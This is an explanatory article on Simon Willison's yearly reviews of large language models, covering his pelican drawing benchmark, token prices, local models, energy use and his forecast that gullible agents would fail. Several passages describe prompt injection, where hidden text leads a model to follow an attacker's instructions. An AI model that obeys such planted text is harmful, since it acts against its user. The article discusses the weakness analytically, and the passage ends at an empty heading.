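# Simon Willison's annual reviews of large language models

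## The author, his method and the review of 2023

Simon Willison is a British-born software developer who has ended every year since 2023 with a long blog post on what people learned that year about large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. He co-created Django, a framework for building websites in Python, and was later an engineering director at Eventbrite, which had bought his start-up, Lanyrd. He now works independently, and his main projects are Datasette, an open source tool for exploring and publishing data, and LLM, a program for running language models from the command line. He started his blog in 2002, according to *About me*, and coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022.

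He posted the first review, *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, on 31 December 2023. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* and *2025: The year in LLMs* followed on the same date in the next two years. According to the word counts on his series page, *LLMs annual review*, the three reviews are about 3,000, 7,500 and 8,300 words long. The series also includes two conference talks, from October 2023 and June 2025. He planned the second talk to cover twelve months but cut it to six because so much had happened. He gave more round-up talks in May, September and November 2026. As of 6 December 2026, he has not published a review of that year.

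A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text, which lets it answer questions, write and code. It processes and produces text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and companies set their prices per million tokens. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It is called a local model when people run it on their own laptop or phone instead of on a company's servers. Willison informally calls a model "GPT-4 class" if it is about as good as the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computation per answer.

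In September 2025, Willison adopted a definition of an agent as an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Willison traces it to a wider weakness he calls gullibility, which is that models tend to treat whatever text they are given as true. An eval is a repeatable test of how well a model, or an application built on one, does a task.

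### How he judges models

Willison reaches most of his verdicts by using the models. In the 2023 review he wrote that he needs a few weeks with a model to develop a good intuition for its strengths and weaknesses, which limits how many he can assess. He takes the same approach in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, from November 2026, where he dates the past year's turning points by when things began to work for him. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model with which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, generally got his everyday problems right. Because this is the testimony of one very experienced programmer, it deserves a good deal of weight on programming and less on work he does not do himself.

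Willison supplements his own experience with the companies' published prices and other people's rankings. In the 2024 review he relied on Chatbot Arena, which began at UC Berkeley. Visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the reply they prefer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. For the 2025 review he used a ranking from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. By then he had lost some trust in the Arena. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released, and in the spring of 2025 Willison (2025) wrote a long explanation of the criticism the site was facing.

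The lack of a good way to compare models had bothered him from the start, and in the 2023 review he called evaluation the worst part of working with LLMs. There were many benchmarks, but none measured whether a model "feels" right for a given task. He also couldn't tell whether small changes to a prompt made any difference, such as capitalizing words to stress that he wanted valid Markdown (a simple text format). He called this "Vibes Based Development" and hoped the field would get past it in 2024.

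A year later, in the 2024 review, Willison recommended automated evals as a remedy. He quoted Amanda Askell of Anthropic, whose advice for writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, was to write the tests first and then look for a prompt that passes them. Willison concluded that writing good automated evals was the skill developers most needed, because a team with a strong set of them can adopt new models faster and build more reliable products. He also complained that good guidance was scarce, and said he was still looking for the best patterns for his own work. He called his own test "a pale imitation of what a real eval suite should look like".

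### The pelican test

That test is a one-sentence prompt: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a picture format written as text, a list of shapes with their coordinates and colours, so a model that can only write can still draw in it. Willison first described the test in October 2024 in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, for which he ran the prompt through 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He said he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such drawings were in the training data. He later added that bicycles and pelicans are both hard to draw, and that a pelican is the wrong shape to ride a bicycle.

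For the June 2025 talk he made the test more systematic. AI Engineer's *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress* reports that he had about 30 drawings by then, too many to compare by eye. He wrote a script that put them side by side in 500 pairings, and had a cheap OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Mini, choose the better of each pair and explain why. He used the choices to produce a chess-style ranking. The judging cost 18 cents, and Willison acknowledged that a stronger model might have judged better.

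While preparing that talk he noticed that the better a model was overall, the better its pelican tended to be. In the 2025 review he reported the correlation and admitted that he had no real explanation for it. Part of it may simply reflect general progress, since newer models were better than older ones at nearly everything and almost any hard task would have shown a similar improvement. The prompt also draws on abilities that matter elsewhere, such as following instructions, writing code and arranging parts in space. But he did not quantify the correlation, and how good a model was "overall" was itself largely a matter of impression.

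The link broke on 16 April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on the same morning. Willison ran Qwen on his laptop as a compressed file of 20.9 gigabytes. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican...*, he reported that Opus got the bicycle frame wrong, even when he tried again at its highest reasoning setting. He also preferred Qwen's drawing for a reserve prompt, a flamingo on a unicycle. Yet he very much doubted that Qwen was the more powerful or useful model. A month later, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, he told the audience at a Python conference that the test had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

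Almost every time Willison posts a model's drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, someone asks how he knows that AI companies are not training their models for his test. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that they would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican, he would test it with other creatures and vehicles, and a drop in quality would reveal the training. He added that the best pelicans at the time still looked awful, and that Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had specifically denied any such training.

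Dylan Castillo later ran that check much more carefully. Willison (2026) reports in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* that Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles to get 48 prompts, then ran each prompt three times through seven models, producing 1,008 drawings. Two other models helped grade them. Pelicans came out no better than other animals, and bicycles no better than other vehicles. No company's models drew a pelican on a bicycle better than their results for pelicans and bicycles separately would predict. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 showed the largest boost on that combination, but it was small and not statistically significant.

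The study rebuts the charge that companies cheat by training models specifically to draw pelicans. It cannot rule out that they train for SVG drawing in general, since that would improve the drawings for all 48 prompts. Somebody at Google evidently has done this. In February 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, posted an animation with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car, and Willison has since written that he knows of no other lab whose staff have worked specifically on SVG. Such training could plausibly make drawings improve faster than general usefulness, though nobody has shown that it explains the Qwen result.

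Willison still runs the test. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, his talk of September 2026, he called it "probably the world's stupidest benchmark", and his posts under the tag *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* cover nearly every major release of that autumn. The written reasoning of one of those models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, began by identifying the prompt as the classic pelican test, so he added a second prompt, for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars. In the same posts he relies increasingly on the firm Artificial Analysis, both for its scores and for its figures on the cost of running its whole benchmark on each model. He finds that cost more informative than the price per token, because models use different numbers of tokens to finish a job.

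### Interests and reception

Willison earns part of his living from the field he reviews. In June 2025, after the first two reviews had appeared, Willison (2025) added a disclosure of his interests to his site, calling his credibility one of his most valuable assets. He accepts no payment for writing about particular topics. Since February 2026 he has sold a weekly banner on his blog and a message at the top of his newsletter, and he states that sponsors have no say in what he writes. Some sponsors sell AI products, such as Greptile, which makes AI code reviewers and advertised in the banner above his September 2026 talk. He also works one day a week for Prime Radiant, an applied AI research lab.

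OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral often show Willison models before release, under embargo or a confidentiality agreement, and often give him free usage and invite him to events. By his account, only OpenAI has ever paid him. It paid for his time at a preview of GPT-5, which it filmed for a launch video in August 2025, and asked for no control over what he wrote. In the 2025 review he said he was still using up a free allowance from Anthropic and would move to its $200-a-month plan when that ran out. Early access may steer his attention towards the companies that grant it, but he has still marked them down, as he did Anthropic for its bicycle frame.

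Willison had a large readership before the series began. His most-read post of 2023, about the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, drew 1.1 million visitors. AI companies also follow his work, including his test of asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Google showed a pelican on a bicycle for a split second in its main developer keynote in May 2025, and Anthropic researchers mentioned the test in a paper that October. In February 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Elon Musk's objections to one of the drawings, whose pedals had no connection to the rear wheel.

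### What he claimed in 2023

Willison called 2023 the breakthrough year for LLMs and judged them a net positive so far. He argued that code might be their best application and that their gullibility was an obstacle to building agents. He was most surprised to find that LLMs are "quite easy to build". A few hundred lines of Python are enough to train a basic one, and the quantity and quality of the training data matter most. A year earlier, only OpenAI had released a generally useful model. By December 2023, he could name eleven other organisations with a model better than OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020.

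His evidence on cost was Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Microsoft reported training it for 14 days on 96 A100 GPUs, chips that companies use to train and run these models, for a total of 32,256 GPU-hours. Using the rates of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, Willison estimated the cost at around $35,000, or about $1.09 per GPU-hour. He inferred that the cost of training had already dropped from millions of dollars to tens of thousands, which was still too much for hobbyists but no longer only within reach of the super-rich. He compared the difficulty to that of building a suspension bridge, which he first said hundreds of countries had done, then corrected the number to the 44 listed on Wikipedia.

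The figure is sound for Phi-2 but misleading as a price for LLMs in general. It covers chip rental for one training run, but not salaries or failed attempts. Microsoft's Phi models also rely heavily on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, and those models cost money to build. The best evidence from 2024 is DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released that Christmas and that ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena. DeepSeek reported 2,788,000 GPU-hours, 86 times as many as Phi-2 and on a faster chip, at an estimated cost of $5,576,000.

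| Model | GPU-hours | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2023) | 32,256 | about $35,000 |
| DeepSeek v3 (2024) | 2,788,000 | about $5.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30,840,000 | no figure in the review |

Meta used eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek to train Llama 3.1 405B, which scored slightly worse. Training a model of a given quality therefore became much cheaper, as Willison had expected, although he warned in his June 2025 talk that DeepSeek's figure might be exaggerated. Training a model close to the best still cost millions. In October 2026 the French company Mistral previewed a model it had trained on its own cluster of 3,800 GPUs, forty times as many as Microsoft used for Phi-2 and of a much later generation. Willison welcomed the model and thought it was perhaps six months behind the best.

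His second claim was that useful models now ran on personal devices. That January he had thought this would take years and require a server costing more than $10,000. Then Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, and within weeks the programmer Georgi Gerganov had it working on a MacBook. Llama 2 followed in July with a license that allowed commercial use. By December Willison was running Mistral 7B on his iPhone, and thousands of models could run on personal devices of some kind. His claim was true when he made it, but it soon understated what was possible. A year later the same laptop ran GPT-4 class models.

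Willison was too hopeful about hobbyists, most of whom could not train a model from scratch. But they could fine-tune one, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Thousands did so and shared the results on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models. Willison observed that the best openly licensed model at any moment was usually the community version fine-tuned on the best mix of data found so far, and rarely one released by a company. He saw this as a huge advantage of open models over closed ones, which had no such crowd working to improve them.

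By the end of 2025 companies and research institutes had taken over the top of the open-weight ranking. In the Artificial Analysis chart that Willison reproduced in his third review, the top five models were trained and released by Chinese companies, and the sixth by OpenAI. None of the 16 entries is a hobbyist's version. Artificial Analysis chooses which models to test, so it may have left out a good community version, but Willison did not mention one either. One likely reason companies pulled ahead is that the gains of 2025 came largely from long and expensive runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. Outsiders still do useful work on open models, much of it converting and shrinking them. The Qwen model that drew a better pelican than Opus was Unsloth's compressed version of Alibaba's original.

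In 2023, no other model, open or closed, had beaten GPT-4. Willison found this frustrating, since OpenAI's model was almost a year old, and concluded that the company must have substantial tricks it had not shared. He allowed that this might change within weeks, and named Google and Mistral as the most likely challengers. Google beat GPT-4 in February 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, ending a lead of about a year, and Anthropic followed in March with Claude 3. By December 2024, 70 models from 18 organisations ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. The 18 were OpenAI itself and 17 others, including Princeton University. Because the ranking is based on visitors' preferences, a model's exact place is uncertain, but a gap of 70 places leaves little doubt that other models had overtaken GPT-4.

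Willison did not predict who would win the legal dispute over copyright. He had followed the subject since September 2022, when he and Andy Baio published what he calls the first major story on the unlicensed images used to train the picture generator Stable Diffusion. He wrote that the makers of almost every major LLM had since trained on unlicensed data too. He separated the legal question from the ethical question of whether it is right to train a model on people's work without permission and then use it to compete with them. He had already heard of copywriters, artists and translators losing work, but only through anecdotes.

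The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the last week of December 2023. Willison recommended the 69-page complaint to his readers for its clear account of how LLMs work. He expected the case to be hard to decide and to have a profound impact on how the technology developed, whatever the outcome. The first expectation held for at least the next two years. In November 2025 the parties were still disputing evidence, and Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's protest against an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the newspaper and its fellow plaintiffs. OpenAI said it knew of no other court that had ordered the production of personal information on such a scale. The impact Willison expected had not yet appeared in his annual reviews, which had no section on copyright in 2024 or 2025.

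## The review of 2024: prices, access and energy

By December 2024, so many organisations had built models better than GPT-4 that Willison no longer found it notable when another did. Much of his review that year covers what these models cost, who could use them and how much energy they needed. He gave figures for several of his claims, which makes them easier to check.

### What a token costs

In December 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4. A year later it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o and $0.15 for GPT-4o mini, a twelfth and a 200th of the GPT-4 price. GPT-4o mini cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheap model of 2023, and Willison found it "massively more capable". Google charged only $0.0375 for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. Willison attributed the price drops to competition and efficiency, and called them his favourite trend of the year.

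Willison calculated how much it would cost to use Flash 8B to write a short description of each of the 68,000 photos in his library. Each photo takes 260 input tokens, and each description takes about 100 output tokens. The input comes to 17,680,000 tokens, or $0.66 at $0.0375 per million. The output comes to 6,800,000 tokens, or $1.02 at $0.15 per million. The total is $1.68, which he found so absurdly cheap that he ran the numbers three times.

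The same job would cost more at 2026 prices. Google now charges more for its cheapest models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*) and 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google, *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was the cheapest model on a price list Willison (2026) drew up in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...*. The last column below applies each model's prices to his token counts, although the number of tokens per photo varies between models.

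| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 68,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B (2024) | $0.0375 | $0.15 | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | $0.25 | $1.50 | $14.62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (2026) | $0.30 | $2.50 | $22.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna (September 2026) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $5.17 |

The newer models are more capable, so the table doesn't show how the price of a fixed level of quality changed. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures this by tracking the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question to score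 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Willison's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a twelvefold fall in one year, is close to that average, but the rate varies widely. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score and less than fivefold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium only until rivals catch up. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that found costs falling 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

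Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. Another reader pointed out that finishing real work also takes retries, checks and human approval, and expected their cost to fall much more slowly.

### Why spending could still rise

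A cheaper GPT-4 saves money only for people who are content with GPT-4. Those who move to each new model may pay more, as many did in the spring of 2026. OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, and Google charged three times as much for Gemini 3.5 Flash as for the previous Flash model. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Willison (2026) suspected that the big companies were testing how high a price developers would tolerate. The new Flash also used more tokens. Artificial Analysis spent $1,551.60 to run its benchmark on the new model, 5.6 times what it had spent on the previous Flash.

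People also send models far more text. In 2023, filling a prompt to GPT-4's standard limit of 8,192 tokens cost about 25 cents. By the end of 2024, every serious provider had a model that accepted at least 100,000 tokens. Sending 100,000 tokens to GPT-4o cost 25 cents, about the same as a full GPT-4 prompt in 2023, even though the price per token had fallen twelvefold.

Users pay for a model's reasoning even when it produces no answer. In September 2026, Willison twice asked Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest setting, for the pelican drawing he usually requests. Both times the model reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens while still planning and returned no drawing. Each attempt cost him $2.56, more than he had estimated it would cost to describe the whole photo library.

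Coding agents use the most tokens because they call a model repeatedly and resend the conversation so far each time. Companies discount this repeated text, known as cached input. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) estimates that it makes up 96 to 99% of a coding agent's token use. The discount can therefore matter more than the headline price. When Anthropic cut only the cached rate for its Fable model by 75%, the cost of using it for coding fell by nearly as much.

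This demand for tokens explains how $200-a-month subscriptions caught on. Nick Turley of OpenAI set ChatGPT's original price of $20 a month in a snap decision based on an online poll. OpenAI added a $200 plan in December 2024, and by the end of 2025 Anthropic had one too, while Google charged $249. Most people would struggle to use $200 worth of tokens in ordinary chat, but Willison found that coding agents used so many on hard tasks that the subscription was much cheaper than paying by the token.

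In the summer of 2026 prices fell again. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, then in September released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the price of the models they replaced. On the same day Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20%, after keeping it the same for five versions. Woolf credits some of this to pressure from open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek. According to figures he reproduces from Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to many models, the average token in October cost 43.3% of what it had in April, but Vercel's customers were spending more in total.

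### GPT-4 class models on a laptop

Willison also judged efficiency by which models he could run on his own computer, a 2023 MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. In March 2023 it could just about run a model of GPT-3 class. In November 2024 it ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which could code well, and in December it ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which he considered GPT-4 class. He had thought a model that good needed a server with at least one GPU costing more than $40,000.

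Most of the improvement came from better training, which packed more ability into fewer parameters. Quantization then made the parameters smaller. Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Rounding each to four bits reduces that to about 35 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Apple's hardware also helped. On a PC, a model normally has to fit in the graphics card's memory, but on a recent Mac the processor and the graphics chip share all the memory. Apple's MLX library made good use of this, and volunteers had converted more than 1,000 models to its format.

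The big models left so little memory for other programs that Willison seldom ran them. Then in January 2025 Mistral released Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model that seemed to him about as good as Llama 3.3 70B. It used roughly a third of the memory, so he could keep his other applications open.

Willison had to wait 21 months to run a model with GPT-4's abilities on his laptop. The delay has since shrunk, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. The largest open models are still too big for laptops and consumer graphics cards. DeepSeek v3 has 685 billion parameters and would fill more than 300 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

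### The end of free access

For a few months in 2024, most of the world could use the three best models without paying. OpenAI opened GPT-4o to free users in May, Anthropic offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet free from its launch in June, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Until then, free users had mostly been limited to GPT-3.5, which Willison thought gave newcomers a very inaccurate idea of what a good LLM could do. He concluded that free access to the best models had ended, "likely permanently", when OpenAI reserved its most capable model, o1 Pro, for people on the new $200 plan. Reasoning models like o1 give better answers by doing more computation, so improving them this way makes free users more expensive to serve.

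The events of 2025 only partly support his view. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. In August OpenAI gave free users of ChatGPT access to GPT-5, with a usage cap, but kept GPT-5 Pro for its more expensive plans. Free users ended the year with much better models than in 2024, though still not the best ones. Google followed the same pattern in May 2026, when it put Gemini 3.5 Flash into its free app and search engine while selling a more powerful Pro line. At the same time, it tripled the price of Flash for developers.

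In 2026 some models became unavailable at any price. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April but said it was too dangerous to release because it could find security holes in software and work out how to exploit them. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version that refused security work. Willison had used it for three days when the US government placed it under export controls that amounted to a ban. He regained access on 1 July. He had been right that the best models would not be free again, but in 2024 he considered only the cost of computation, not restrictions based on security.

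### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

When DeepSeek v3 came out at Christmas 2024, Willison asked in a heading whether the best available LLM had cost less than $6 million to train. His answer was "Not quite, but almost!" The $5,576,000 he quoted is DeepSeek's 2,788,000 GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price of $2 an hour. At that rate, Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. The elevenfold gap doesn't depend on the price chosen, but it is only a rough guide to efficiency because the two companies used different chips. DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export limits, and Willison thought those limits had led to some of the savings.

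Like the estimate for Phi-2, the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek v3 covers only the chip time for one training run. It leaves out the experiments that led to the design and the cost of DeepSeek's R1 model, which generated some of v3's training data. Repeating the work from scratch would cost a company far more, even if it rented every chip.

On 27 January 2025, a week after the release of R1, Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value. Willison described the sell-off as investors panicking that AI might not be an American monopoly after all. Nvidia would also be worth less if good models needed so few chips. Its shares soon recovered, and by the end of 2025 they were well above their level before R1.

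Cheaper training has not reduced what AI companies spend on computing. Josh You calculates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Willison wondered in the 2024 review whether DeepSeek's result meant the industry was building more than it needed. The companies evidently used each gain in efficiency to train and run more.

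### The energy of one prompt

Willison's 2024 review covered the environment under two headings, "The environmental impact got better" and "The environmental impact got much, much worse". Under the first, he argued that falling prices reflected falling energy use per prompt, and that individuals need not feel guilty about the vast majority of their prompts. He guessed that the harm from a prompt was negligible compared with driving a car down the street, or perhaps even watching a video on YouTube.

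Low prices prove little if companies are selling below cost, an objection Lehr later raised against Epoch AI's figures. Willison said he had it "on good authority" that neither Google nor Amazon was running prompts at a loss on their cheap Gemini and Nova models. He did not name the source, so readers had to take his word for it. If the source was right, the price of a prompt limits how much energy it could have used. Describing his photo of butterflies cost 0.0024 cents, which would buy 0.24 watt-hours of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Google could not have used more than that without losing money.

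Google later reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, by coincidence the same figure. Of this, the AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory around them used 0.06, and idle reserve machines and building overhead, such as cooling, used 0.02 each. A narrower method that other researchers had used would have given 0.10 watt-hours. An electric car that needs 150 watt-hours per kilometre uses as much energy in 100 metres as about 60 of these prompts, so Willison's comparison with driving holds up well.

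The measurement comes from a company that benefits from a low number and has its own efficient chips. A median also doesn't show how much energy the heaviest users consume. A coding agent may call a model hundreds of times in one task, each time with a long conversation attached, and no comparable figure exists for that kind of use. Willison's reassurance was sound for someone asking a chatbot questions in 2024, but it is much weaker for someone who runs agents all day.

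### Data centers and railways

Under his second heading, Willison wrote that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were spending billions of dollars on new data centers, with a very material effect on the electricity grid and the environment. There was even talk of new nuclear power stations, which can take decades to build. He doubted that all of this construction was necessary, but he understood why no executive wanted to argue against it and turn out to be wrong.

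The two claims are consistent, since the energy per prompt can fall while the total rises. But they are harder to separate when assigning responsibility, because companies build data centers expecting people to send many more prompts. Willison moved towards this view a year later, when he described the Jevons paradox in his 2025 review: using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it. His example was a subscriber who spends $200 a month to put millions of tokens through coding agents. The share of people who use AI almost daily has also more than doubled, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*.

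Willison nearly left the environment out of the 2025 review because he was not sure anyone had learned anything new, but the public's reaction changed his mind. In December 2025, more than 200 environmental groups demanded a halt to new data centers in the United States, and local opposition was rising sharply. He agreed with the opponents about energy, carbon emissions and noise. But the writer Andy Masley had convinced him that the worry over water was mostly overblown, and Willison thought it distracted people from the real problems.

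Willison had cited the railways of the nineteenth century as a precedent. Rival companies sometimes laid lines along the same route, and many lines proved unnecessary. The resulting bubbles contributed to several financial crashes, including the Panic of 1873, and left behind bankruptcies, environmental damage and a lot of useful track. On his blog werd.io, Ben Werdmuller called the comparison inspired but noted that cryptocurrency's supporters had also promised useful infrastructure after a crash.

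As of late 2026, AI companies have rushed to build just as the railways did, but they have not yet been left with unused capacity as the railways were. Epoch AI reported in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. There could still be a bubble, because much of that demand comes from AI companies spending in anticipation of future sales.

If a crash came, less of the investment might survive than with the railways. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier estimate that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, and that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. Railway track can carry trains for decades, but newer chips make a server uncompetitive within a few years. The buildings and power connections would last longer, and a later owner could fill them with new machines.

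## The forecast that agents would fail, and what happened in 2025

In his 2024 review, Willison claimed that agents had not yet arrived, and he soon turned this claim into a forecast. In January 2025 and again a year later, Willison (2026) published predictions for the next one, three and six years, which he had made on the podcast Oxide and Friends. He had not made public predictions before 2025. The first item on his 2025 list was that agents would "fail to happen, again", and he based this on an argument he had been making since 2023.

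### Why a gullible model makes a poor assistant

In the 2023 review, Willison started from the idea that a language model accepts as true what is in its training data, then any fine-tuning data, then the prompt. It has to accept what people give it to be useful as a tool. But a personal assistant also deals with strangers, some of whom lie, and a human assistant who believed everything they heard could do little for their employer.

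He thought this explained why he had seen many exciting agent prototypes that year but few, if any, agents in real use. He also suspected that nobody could fully solve gullibility without first building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any job a person can. If so, agents might not be practical until AGI exists.

His view had barely changed a year later. Under the heading that agents "still haven't really happened yet", Willison wrote that he had seen very little progress against prompt injection in 2024. He asked how good a travel agent, a digital assistant or even a research tool could be if it couldn't tell truth from fiction. His example was Google Search, which had just described "Encanto 2", a film that doesn't exist, by summarising an invented listing on a fan fiction wiki.

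### The forecast and its exceptions

People used the word "agent" in so many ways that Willison had to pick a meaning before making his forecast. He chose what he called the travel agent definition, in which an AI assistant goes out into the world and acts semi-autonomously on its user's behalf. He thought it was a really bad idea to let the models of the time decide what to spend money on, because they were too unreliable and, more importantly, too gullible. An assistant with a credit card might buy from the first website that claimed to offer the best bargains. He said he would be very surprised if any model released in the next twelve months was reliable enough for this.

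He exempted coding assistants and research assistants from the forecast because both had already proved useful. He had been trying Google's Deep Research, which runs many searches and writes a report. When he asked it to find other pelican roosts like the one at his local harbour, it drew up a plan, consulted dozens of websites and found a survey that ranked the harbour second, with an average of 1,481 birds. Ten days earlier he had listed research tools among the things that gullibility would spoil, but he gave more weight to his experience with Deep Research than to that argument.

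Willison's reasons for exempting code went back to his 2023 review, where he pointed out that programming languages have far simpler grammar than English or Chinese. He also wrote that code offers a defence against hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. If a model calls a function that doesn't exist, the program fails when it runs. The model can then read the error message, rewrite the code and keep trying until it works. ChatGPT's Code Interpreter had done this since early 2023. Willison wished there were something similar for checking facts in ordinary prose.

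### How checkable tasks produced reasoning models

Code that a computer can check also suits reinforcement learning. The model attempts a mathematical puzzle or a coding task with tests, and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes whatever led to a high score more likely, so nobody has to write out the correct steps.

In the 2025 review, Willison quoted his favourite explanation of the result, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that models trained this way learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate calculations and switch back and forth between strategies, which looks like reasoning to people. Karpathy added that the method improved models so much per dollar that developers gave it computing power originally meant for pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning from text. The models of 2025 were therefore about as large as earlier ones but had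 much longer reinforcement learning runs.

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. That December it announced o3, which performed impressively on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The test probably used more than $1,000,000 of computing. Willison considered the approach a genuine step forward for solving much harder problems, but he doubted that many people had real-world problems worth so much computation and said he had none himself.

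Willison may well have been right about million-dollar answers, but reasoning soon proved useful at ordinary prices. He says in his 2025 review that he took a while to see what it was for. The early demonstrations had models solve logic puzzles and count the Rs in "strawberry", which he didn't need to do in his daily work. He eventually concluded that the main benefit of reasoning was in driving tools.

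A job that involves tools usually takes many steps, and any of them can go wrong. A reasoning model can plan the steps, carry one out, examine the result and change the plan. When debugging, for example, it can trace an error back through layers of code to its cause. Willison found that a good reasoning model could diagnose even the worst bugs this way, provided it could read and run the code. Search improved too. Earlier attempts to connect models to search engines had given questionable results, but GPT-5 Thinking could often answer even his more complex research questions.

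### Coding agents take off

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as only the second item in its announcement of a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison later called it the most impactful event of the year. Programmers ran it from the command line, where they type instructions as text, and he had long wondered whether that was too niche for an LLM tool to become popular. By 2 December, Anthropic put Claude Code's revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Such a rate projects recent sales over a full year, so the product earned less than that in 2025, but it still means that a great many customers were paying for an agent.

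Companies also began to run coding agents on remote machines. OpenAI and Google each launched one in May, and Anthropic followed in October with Claude Code for web. The user describes a task, and the agent works on it alone and submits its changes for review. Willison used Anthropic's version almost every day, often starting several tasks from his phone. An agent on a remote machine couldn't damage his laptop, a risk he and many others accepted when they let agents run unsupervised on their own computers.

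His review also included a measurement by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR times how long people take to complete software tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The best models of 2024 managed tasks of less than 30 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached nearly five hours. This is independent evidence of rapid progress in programming, but a 50% success rate is far too low for an assistant that can spend its user's money.

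The assistants he had predicted would fail did much worse that year. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser, and in October it released its own browser, Atlas. Willison tried browser agents a few times, supervising them very closely. He found them handy for some jobs, but they were slow and clumsy and often missed the buttons they were supposed to click.

### What counts as an agent

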